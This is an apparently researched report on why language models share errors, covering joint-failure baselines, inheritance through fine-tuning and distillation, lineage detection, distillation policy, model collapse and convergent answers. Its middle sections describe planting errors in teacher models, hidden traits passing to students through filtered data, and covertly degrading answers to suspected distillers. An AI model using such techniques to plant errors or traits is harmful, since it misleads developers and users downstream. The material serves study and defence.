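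Different models' average errors on the same questions were also correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 using methods less sensitive to extreme values. Similar training text, features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could have caused this. The answer key was probably not the main cause, because a check found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only 5.3%.

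Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to decide from theory what a null model may explain, because a better fit does not prove that the model is right. Someone who wants to know whether companies' similar training methods cause shared errors should not use a null model that treats the effects of those methods as ordinary differences in skill.

Jo and colleagues follow this advice by giving each model two abilities instead of one and looking at how the models group together. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that seemed to follow the models' developers and families. The clusters had little to do with overall accuracy, and accuracy on different types of question did not support the idea that one cluster was better at mathematics and the other at reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that the second ability was picking up shared origins, so the null model should not include it, and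 that some of the excess agreement on Hugging Face is real.

On HELM, the two abilities merged into one that closely followed accuracy. This fits independent models of differing ability, but it also fits models too alike for the analysis to detect what they share. The near-disappearance of the HELM correlations is therefore weak evidence that those models err independently, and Jo and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of this.

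### Monoculture or multiplicity

Fairness research gives two opposing accounts of how alike models are. One is monoculture, in which a person rejected by one model is also rejected by the others. The other is model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but make different decisions about the same person, so the outcome depends on which model an organisation uses.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested both accounts with 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four variations of the prompt, and found some support for each. Models were more alike than the multiplicity account suggests, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

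The result depends on which models are included and how many. According to its code page, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity* included models whose accuracy was within 0.05 of the best. This makes sense for studying the models an organisation might choose, but it leaves out weaker models, which tend to make different errors from strong ones. An applicant is universally rejected only if every model rejects them, so adding models can lower the rate of universal rejection but never raise it. A rate measured across dozens of models may therefore be much lower than the rate for someone who applies to three employers.

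Average error rates do not show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical job markets in which employers wrongly reject 20% of suitable candidates. In one, some candidates are rejected by every employer, while in the other the same number of mistakes is spread across different people and everyone gets a job. A candidate rejected everywhere is equally badly off whether the employers' models share a flaw or the application was hard to assess.

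The two accounts also differ in what they treat as harmful. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, notes that some writers see no moral or legal problem in arbitrary hiring decisions in themselves. It describes controlled multiplicity as desirable where uniform rejection is the greater concern.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

Someone who relies on a vote or a reviewer needs to know how often the models fail together, whatever the cause. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 250 of the 1,000 questions. Each model makes 400 errors, so the other model exposes only 150 of them, or 37.5%. Gorbett and colleagues call this share coverage and calculate it as one minus the ratio of the joint failure rate to the better model's error rate. Removing the effect of difficulty would make the models look independent and give a coverage of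 60%, far too high for these questions.

Someone deciding whether to replace one of the models needs to know why they fail together. Suppose another pair has the same error rates and also has 250 joint failures, but all the questions are equally hard for other models, and the two learned their shared mistakes from the same teacher. Replacing one of them with an unrelated model of equal accuracy would reduce joint failures to 160. In the pair whose joint failures come from question difficulty, the same replacement would leave the number at 250, and reducing it would require a model that is better at the hard questions.

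| Decision | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Whether to trust a vote | How often the vote is wrong on questions like those in actual use |
| Whether to trust a reviewer | Coverage, without an adjustment for difficulty |
| Whether to replace a model with another of equal accuracy | Excess joint failures after allowing for difficulty |
| Whether to train a model on different data | Excess both before and after allowing for difficulty |

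The last decision needs both figures because "hard" may only mean hard for today's models. The car-wash question is easy for people, but if most models miss it, an item response model will give it a high difficulty. A model trained on different data might get it right. The excess left after adjusting for difficulty can therefore understate what different training would achieve. The unadjusted excess can overstate it, because it includes questions that are hard for any model.

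An evaluator can guard against most of these problems by taking four steps:

1. State the null model. Say whether it allows for accuracy, difficulty, tempting wrong options or different kinds of skill, and explain why each belongs there.
2. Vary the null model. If the excess remains under every reasonable choice, the finding is robust. If it does not, look for a pattern in which models agree, such as a common developer. This is harder for free-form text, because Jo and colleagues do not yet know what a suitable null model for it would be.
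3. Widen the population. Add models from other developers and families, and questions that cover different skills and levels of difficulty. Then remove near-duplicates and unusual models one at a time to see whether the result depends on them.
4. Report both the total joint failure rate and the excess. For the example with easy and hard questions, a full report would say that both models failed on 25% of the questions, compared with 16% expected from accuracy alone and 25% expected from accuracy and difficulty together.

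## Tracing errors inherited through fine-tuning and distillation

Two models may make the same mistake because one of them came from the other, or because both came from a third. Fine-tuning passes mistakes on through copied weights, and distillation through copied outputs.

### Copying weights and copying outputs

A fine-tune begins as an exact copy of its base model, mistakes included, and training on new data usually changes the weights only slightly. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compared Alibaba's chat model Qwen3-1.7B with its base model. A typical weight matrix had changed by about 9% of its magnitude, compared with about 0.1% in eight other fine-tunes of the same base. A mistake that the new data does not address will probably survive such small changes.

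Results from a model's relatives help predict which questions it will get right. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tested this on up to 2,934 models from Hugging Face and about 21,000 benchmark questions. Their simplest method predicts a model's result on a question by averaging the results of its parents and offspring. Another method, which pulls the estimates for related models closer together, raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7–10 percentage points over methods that ignored ancestry. The study scored answers only as right or wrong, so it does not show how often relatives choose the same wrong option.

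A student can learn a teacher's mistakes from three kinds of output:

- **Labels.** The student trains on the teacher's final answers. If the teacher recommends walking to the car wash, the student learns "walk" as the correct answer.
- **Probabilities.** The student learns how likely the teacher is to produce each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. It can then pick up a tempting wrong answer even from a question that the teacher gets right, because the teacher still gives that answer some probability.
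- **Reasoning traces.** The student trains on the teacher's written steps. A faulty step sometimes leads to a correct answer, so removing examples with wrong answers will not remove every faulty step.

Many student models start as a copy of a base model, so they can inherit mistakes from both the base and the teacher. Ritch compared models' short completions of the same prompts using PhyloLM, an existing distance measure that is lower for models with more similar outputs. The median distance was 0.25 between a fine-tune and its base, 0.78 between separately trained models from one lab, and 1.16 between models from different labs. Distilled students were closer to their base (0.52) than to their teacher (0.99). The bases had been about as far from the teachers before distillation (0.80), so there was no sign that distillation had brought the students closer. However, only seven comparisons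 involved teachers, and short completions could easily miss a shared mistake about a specialised subject.

### What a vote of students can correct

Suppose a teacher is wrong on 10% of yes/no questions. Three students inherit all these errors, and each independently errs on 5% of the remaining questions. Each student is then wrong on 14.5% of questions (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05).

A majority vote removes most of the errors the students added. At least two of the three students are wrong on only 0.725% of the questions that the teacher gets right, but all three are wrong whenever the teacher is. The majority is therefore wrong on 10.7% of questions, slightly more than the teacher alone. A majority vote of three independent models, each wrong on 14.5% of questions, would be wrong on 5.7%.

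Further training might correct some of the inherited errors. The three students may unlearn the same errors if they all train on the same new data, or a different selection each if their data differs. The table assumes that each student unlearns a random selection and makes no new mistakes.

| Inherited errors each student unlearns | Majority wrong, same data | Majority wrong, different data | All three wrong, same data | All three wrong, different data |
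|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

Training students on different data improves their majority vote only if each student unlearns more than half of the errors it inherited. If they unlearn fewer, most students still make any given inherited error and outvote those that have unlearned it. With a reliable checker, different data helps even if each student unlearns only a few errors, because only one student has to be right.

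The evidence on how much real training removes inherited mistakes is indirect. Ritch examined nine models whose developers had continued a base model's pretraining on more text. Their median weight distance from the base was 1.44, on a scale where a copy scores 0 and unrelated models score about 1.57. Their outputs had changed much less, with a median distance of 0.43, compared with 0.78 for separately trained models from one lab. The sample is too small to rule out that the two output distances are the same, but large changes to the weights clearly need not produce equally large changes in behaviour. To correct inherited mistakes, the new data also has to be relevant to them. For example, models fine-tuned from the same base on medicine, finance and poetry would probably all keep its mistakes about law.

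### Systematic errors and random noise

More answers from the teacher do not help the student if the teacher is consistently wrong. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) proved this for a family of statistical methods in which the teacher has a fixed bias and the student sees different kinds of input from those the teacher trained on. A student that matched the teacher's outputs kept an error that no amount of data could remove.

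In their alternative, the teacher uses real labelled examples to learn where the student's predictions are too high or too low. The student then adjusts, and the two steps repeat. In theory, this greatly reduces the effect of the teacher's bias, and tests on artificial data and a small image collection supported that result. The method needs correct labels for some examples, so the correction depends on information from outside both models.

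Random noise in a teacher's answers, by contrast, makes students disagree with one another. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained 1,000 students on house price data at each of several levels of teacher noise. The variance between students' predictions grew in proportion to the teacher's noise for linear regression, and faster than that for small neural networks. The students also became less accurate.

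Suppose a teacher overestimates every probability by 10 percentage points and its students inherit this bias. Noise in the teacher's answers also adds an independent error, with a standard deviation of 10 points, to each student's forecasts. One student's average squared error is 0.01 from the bias plus 0.01 from the noise, or 0.02. Averaging the forecasts of ten students reduces the noise term to 0.001 but leaves the bias term at 0.01.

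A developer can also reduce the noise before training by averaging several teacher answers to each question. Cui and Pei show that averaging k answers divides the noise variance by k. But if several developers train on the same published set of sampled answers, their student models may share the set's chance mistakes as well as the teacher's consistent ones.

### Planting an error in a teacher

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in teacher models and measured how many reached the student models. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token.

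In the main task, a model received eight items and had to list a score for each. The researchers fine-tuned the teachers on lists that each had a 20% chance of stopping after the seventh item. The teachers then stopped early in 19–22% of their answers, while the students initially did so in at most one answer in 808. The students trained for 42 steps of 128 prompts each, with several runs for each setting.

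The training objective was either forward or reverse KL divergence, which both measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Forward KL weights each difference by the teacher's probability for a token, so the student learns whatever the teacher often does. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probability, so a token the student almost never produces has little effect on training.

Let q be the teacher's probability of making the error and p the student's. In a simplified account, each time the student reaches the point where the error can occur, its log-odds of making the error change in proportion to:

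forward KL: q − p

reverse KL: p(1 − p) × [log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))]

If q is 20% and p is 0.07%, the forward value is about 0.2 and the reverse value about 0.004, roughly 50 times smaller. Both values are zero when p = q, so either objective should eventually bring the student to the teacher's error rate.

The table gives the increase in error rate, in percentage points, for one student from each model family. The last column gives the increase after 71 steps of ordinary training on text the teacher wrote.

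| Student | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Teacher-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

The objectives differed in the same way on a repeated item number and two errors in database queries. To test their explanation, the researchers enlarged reverse KL's adjustments at the point of the error to the size forward KL would have produced, without changing their direction. Both students they tried this on then acquired the error.

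With reverse KL, a student takes longer to learn a rare error from its teacher, but it may still learn it. When training lasted five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 runs reached the teacher's error rate. Reverse KL also gave little protection when the student already made the error occasionally. Qwen3 students that started with an error rate of at least 0.11% reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. This is a concern for error diversity because a misconception common on the web may already be present in both teacher and student.

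Standard tests can miss an inherited error. With Qwen3, the students' most likely answer was almost always still valid, even when their sampled answers contained the error as often as the teacher's did. The researchers therefore recommend testing distilled students on sampled answers too.

These experiments measured how often students acquire a tendency to err, not how often they err on the same question. If three students each leave out the last item in a random 20% of answers, at least two of them do so on the same question only 10.4% of the time, so a majority vote still helps. A vote would not correct an error that every student makes in most of its answers to the same question. The planted errors were also simple and depended on a single token, so the rates may not apply to a mistaken belief or a flawed argument.

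### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing a teacher's visible mistakes from its outputs may not be enough to keep a student model from inheriting them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They gave a teacher a preference for one animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out any explicit reference to the animal. Students trained on the numbers still came to prefer that animal.

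Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) attributes the transfer to the coordinate system that two networks share when they start from the same weights.

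Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. They tried many training settings on small open-weight models whose developers had varied the starting weights and training data separately. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models had the same starting weights but were trained on their data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When both the weights and the order differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, though a few of those students still showed large increases, including one of 61 points.

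Some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. The new sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models.

Other kinds of transfer may not depend on shared weights. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students from a separately trained base model acquired a trait at least as strongly as students that shared the teacher's starting weights. The paper attributes this to learned token relationships shared by separately trained models.

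These experiments suggest that developers should expect more hidden inheritance when they distil one Qwen fine-tune into another than when the teacher and student have different base models. Because the inherited trait was a liking for an animal, the experiments do not show how often factual errors spread this way.

### Family trees of open-weight models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the declared ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with a Granite language model from IBM and contains 147 models across five generations. Five of the base model's 18 direct offspring are fine-tunes, and the rest are quantizations, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have offspring of their own.

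The trees vary greatly in size. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 direct links between a parent and a fine-tune, and nearly 120 million pairs of fine-tunes that share a parent, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings.

Models in one family also resemble one another, and siblings, which are adapted from the same parent, resemble each other more than they resemble that parent. This suggests that developers tend to adapt a popular base in similar ways, for example by narrowing it to English. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions, such as their licences, languages and tasks, rather than their answers, so their finding does not show that siblings make the same mistakes.

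By 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models dominated new fine-tunes. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that they were the base for 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Meta's Llama models accounted for 11%, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Two new derivatives picked at random from February 2026 would both have come from Qwen about 48% of the time. Researchers also favor Qwen, which made up half of the open-weight choices in 2026 papers that used only one model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

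These shares overstate how much the models have in common. The Qwen name covers many separately trained base models, so two fine-tunes of different Qwen bases need not share any weights. In Kim and colleagues' regression, a common developer added only a few percentage points to how often wrong answers match. Patterns of use also differ from patterns of fine-tuning. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open-weight models in January 2026, with 31% and 27% of the text processed.

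### Finding undeclared ancestry

Uploaders to Hugging Face choose whether to name a model's parent, and the site does not verify what they enter. Documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's description is about twice as long as its offspring's, on average. Evaluators may therefore have to infer whether two models are related.

Ritch's method, Spanner, uses the models' weights. It describes each model's layers in terms of tokens that both models share, then measures the angle between the sets of operations that the layers can represent. This works even if the models differ in size or design. Ritch tested Spanner on 83 known parent-offspring pairs, with a threshold at which it wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs from different labs. Spanner found 98.8% of the real pairs, while PhyloLM, which uses only outputs, found 66.3%. When the unrelated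 pairs included models from the same lab, the rates fell to 94.0% and 61.5%.

Spanner's main limitation is that it can link two models only if enough of the original weights remain. It missed one pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, because Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling from larger models, which left too little of the original weights to recognise. Spanner cannot detect distillation alone, because the student never receives the teacher's weights. Spanner also cannot tell which of two related models came first, and Ritch did not test it against people trying to hide a model's origins.

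Ritch also checked 101 declared parents on Hugging Face. In two cases the weights showed no relation to the declared parent. Several other models were closer to a different relative, such as the base version of the declared chat model. Declared parents are therefore mostly reliable in this sample, but relying on them would miss any undeclared parent.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring which models descend from which without seeing their weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and models derived from it inherit the increase. If model B fits both medical and legal examples unusually well while model A fits only the medical ones, B probably descends from A. The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when given the actual training examples,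 compared with about 17% by chance in trees of seven models. It would probably do worse on real collections of models, because the researchers built all the test trees themselves, and the method requires a list of every fine-tuning task and assumes that no intermediate model is missing.

Neither method settles whether a closed model learned from another company's outputs. An evaluator in that position can still measure shared wrong answers directly.

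### Open weights and diversity

Open weights let far more people look for a model's mistakes and correct them. Anyone can test the model, examine its internal workings, or train it on data its developer did not have. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of downloads going to Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen sharply as downloads shifted to independent developers, community groups and Chinese companies. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records may correct mistakes the developer would not have noticed.

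The main objection is that thousands of altered models can come from a single set of weights. A flaw in the base that most fine-tuning doesn't change will survive in most of them, and so will weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Ogawa and colleagues cite a finding that adversarial prompts designed for a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed for unrelated models. Corrections don't spread as easily, because a developer who fixes the base in a new release does not change the copies other people have already altered.

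Whether open weights reduce diversity overall depends on what people would have used instead. A large company that might have trained its own base model may decide not to if a good free one is available. Most small developers could never afford to train one, so they would probably have used one of a few closed models. When they fine-tune Qwen instead, they at least add a model that somebody can alter. The benefit would be larger if the fine-tunes came from several base models with different training histories.

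### What limits on distillation may do

In April 2026, the White House accused groups, mainly Chinese, of copying American models through millions of queries (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had collected outputs, including reasoning traces, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that Alibaba had used distillation to improve Qwen (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

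If the agencies are right about Qwen, it may have inherited some mistakes from American models, and most new open-weight fine-tunes are built on Qwen. Someone who uses a Qwen fine-tune to check Claude's or GPT's work should therefore first measure the errors the two models share. The advisory does not show how many errors Qwen inherited, if any.

The restrictions on distillation so far are mostly technical. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in October that the US government had not put the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy. Anthropic had introduced safeguards, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract reasoning.

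Less distillation could make errors more diverse, because developers would have to rely more on their own data and methods. In the earlier example, replacing three students of one teacher with three independent models of equal accuracy would cut the majority's error rate from 10.7% to 5.7%, but real replacements might be less accurate. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Comparing the errors of ByteDance's models with those of the six named companies' models is one way to estimate how much distillation adds to shared mistakes.

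Restricting distillation from only some models could increase shared errors by pushing developers towards the same teacher. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese companies turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls. Student models that once learned from several American models may now share more of Gemini's mistakes.

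Another countermeasure could add shared errors directly. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the American agencies want providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. In the ErrOPD experiments, students trained on teacher-written text made a planted error about as often as the teacher did. If a provider made similar alterations for every suspected distiller, several companies' models might learn the same false answers, and fine-tuning could pass these on to people who had no part in the distillation.

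Restrictions may also leave fewer competitive base models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that limits on distillation and on access to overseas data centres have delayed new Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. If some of these developers fall too far behind for their models to be useful, there would be fewer models to correct each other's errors, so collective correction could weaken even if the remaining models' errors were less similar than before.

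## Checking what models learn from shared machine-written text

A model can pick up another model's mistakes without being distilled from it. People publish text that models wrote, and developers collect it from the web to train new models. If the same text enters every developer's training data, models that share no weights or teacher can still acquire the same gaps and errors.

### How rare content disappears

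*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which successive generations of models, each trained on the previous generation's output, gradually lose information about the original data, starting with rare content.

Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions a certain rare disease, and a model learns this rate exactly and writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A model trained only on those documents would then never learn about it and could not pass it on. If some do mention it, the next model learns their rate, and the mentions could still be lost in the next round. After ten rounds, there is an 84% chance that no document mentions the disease. If the original rate had been ten in 1,000, the chance would be 18%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*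 (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

This happens even though every model in the example learns perfectly. Real models also learn imperfectly, and these errors accumulate too.

Sharing text affects which models lose a fact. Suppose ten models each start with 1,000 documents, one of which mentions the fact. If each model trains only on its own output, it has an 84% chance of losing the fact within ten rounds, and the chance that all ten lose it is 18%. If all ten instead train on their pooled output, the fact starts with ten mentions in 10,000 documents, and the chance that it disappears is again 18%. Pooling makes each model much more likely to retain the fact, but the ten models always retain or lose it together, so they can never correct one another about it.

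Shumailov and colleagues tested a single line of models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on human-written test articles, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens each time. Later models were 20 to 28 points worse. When 10% of the original text stayed in each round's training data, the models got only slightly worse, although they also made ten passes over the data instead of five.

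### Keeping the original text

Those experiments replaced most or all of the earlier text with machine-written text, but on the web machine-written text mostly adds to what is already there. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training small language models on children's stories. The models got worse when each round's output replaced the earlier stories, but later models did as well as the first or better when the output was added to them. Replacing the stories with a larger amount of machine text slowed the damage but did not stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting text even when it is machine-written.

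In linear regression, each round adds some random error. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount, so the tenth model has ten times the first model's error. If data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's. This sum is 1.55 for the tenth model and never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645), however many rounds follow, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) explains.

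Rare content can disappear even when the average error stays below a limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate faces. With accumulated data, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but later models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof counts only error that grows without limit as collapse, while *Strong Model Collapse* counts any lasting disadvantage compared with training on real data alone, so the same model can collapse under the second definition but not the first. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard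 statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

### Dividing the text among several models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether a group of models resists collapse better than one. They divided about 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After fine-tuning on its share, each model continued passages from that share. Hodel and West then pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models for the next round of training, and repeated this for ten rounds. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each of 16 models trained on a sixteenth of it. They ran the experiment separately with OPT-125m and GPT-2, an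 early OpenAI model of about the same size.

They measured diversity with a formula from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ wₘ ln wₘ)

Here wₘ is model m's share of the group. Four equal models give D = 4, while one model with a 70% share and three with 10% each give about 2.6. All the shares in the experiment were equal, so D was the number of models. D does not measure how different the models were, so four identical copies would also give D = 4.

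To score a group, Hodel and West averaged its models' perplexities on human-written test articles and then averaged the results over all rounds so far. A single model had the best score for up to three rounds with OPT and two with GPT-2, because it had all the original text. But its perplexity rose quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, four models did best in both families. The best group size never fell as the number of rounds grew, and with OPT it was still rising when the researchers extended the experiment to 20 rounds.

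They also varied the conditions:

- **Larger models.** With models of about 350 million parameters, the best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16 in both families. Single models collapsed more severely than before, while the larger groups did better.
- **More text.** Using all 2.1 million tokens had mixed effects. It raised the best number for the larger OPT model over shorter periods but lowered it for GPT-2.
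- **Fresh human text.** Replacing 10% of the machine text with original text in each round helped, especially when there was only one model. This narrowed the gap between groups, but the best number changed little.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The main experiment used no randomness. A temperature of 0.5 made almost no difference, and 1.0 helped the single model slightly. At 2.0, perplexity rose sharply in the early rounds, and the more diverse groups did much worse. The best number again changed little.

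Hodel and West suggest two reasons for the benefit. First, a model learns little from its own output, but another model's output may contain something it lacks. Second, once the machine-written text is worse than what a model already knows, training on less of it does less harm. The second reason has little to do with diversity, because a single model could also train on less of that text.

Hodel and West gave OPT and GPT-2 the same text and varied only which model each was paired with. Each did better when paired with the other than with a second copy of itself. Because both gained, this was not just a weak model learning from a stronger one. Adding a second, identical model did not prevent collapse.

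### Would the result hold for frontier models?

The larger models in the experiment had about 350 million parameters, while frontier models probably have thousands of times as many. The trend from 125 million to 350 million parameters favours diversity, but that is less than a threefold increase in size.

The training data also differ. Frontier developers can keep their old human-written text and add to it, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found little or no damage in that case. Hodel and West's test with 10% fresh text does not cover that case, because the other 90% was new machine text in every round. Hodel and West's result would carry over only if machine text crowded out human text over several rounds and developers could not filter out the worst of it.

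The benefit would also have to outweigh the harm of training each model on less data. No company is likely to accept a weaker model now so that everyone's models are better several generations later. This tradeoff may be avoidable. In another of Hodel and West's tests, two models trained on different text did better throughout than two models trained on the same half. A developer with data that nobody else has could therefore add diversity without training its own model on less data.

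Even if all this held, the experiment would not show that the models correct one another. Its score is an average over individual models, so it does not show whether they predict the same passages poorly. Hodel and West did not measure shared errors or combine the models' predictions. Every model trained on random portions of the same pool, so their differences may well have shrunk over time, making any diversity temporary at best. A direct test would count how often the models fail on the same passages after each round.

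### One-word answers from 105 models

If shared training text makes models alike, they should tend to give the same answers to questions where many answers are equally good. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers 96 such questions, eight times each. A typical prompt was "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," and 95% of the answers were "oak". For tools, 95% were "hammer", and for vegetables, 92% were "carrot". Asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

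Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it is given the other models' answers:

surprisal = −log₂[(matching answers + 1) / (all answers from other models + number of distinct answers)]

The additions keep the score finite when no other model gave that answer. An answer with a 95% share scores about 0.07 bits, and one with a 1% share scores about 6.6 bits. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

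Models from different companies agreed with each other. The 87 models from major developers agreed slightly more than the full set, so small or unusual models do not explain the agreement. Models that did not give the most common answer also tended to choose the same alternative. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Models from the same family shared rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict, but this was in addition to the agreement across companies.

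People agree on such questions too, so even independent minds would show some agreement. In 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer's share averaged 36% among people and 69% among models. When listing trees, 31% of people named "oak" first. The comparison is rough because the human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could.

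Exact matching of single words avoids a problem with earlier evidence. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' answers to open-ended prompts were so alike that they formed an "Artificial Hivemind". They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and took a similarity above 0.8 between two answers as a sign of convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed that threshold even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

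### Whether post-training is the cause

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers, then moves to training on preferences or rewards. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, so Parikh could measure how often each copy gave the most common answer in the census.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
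|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference, but part of the increase came from models learning to answer questions at all. To allow for this, Parikh checked how the base models ranked about six of the census's leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left this share unchanged at 68%.

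In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested the same idea by experiment. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors, none about the five topics tested later. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48–92% of answers. When it compared the topic to food, the model did not use it, though five to seven copies of a food metaphor about time were enough to change the answer. Fine-tuning thus mostly brought out preferences that the base model already had.

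Base models differed in some of their preferences. When the researchers began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of answers, while OLMo and Qwen usually compared it to a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. A model can therefore give similar answers repeatedly even when other models answer differently. The experiments tested only metaphors, and the researchers fine-tuned only one small base model.

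Post-training choices still affect output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of OLMo 3 and found that how much a given training method reduced diversity depended on the data. Two DeepSeek models in the census descend from the same base but scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits.

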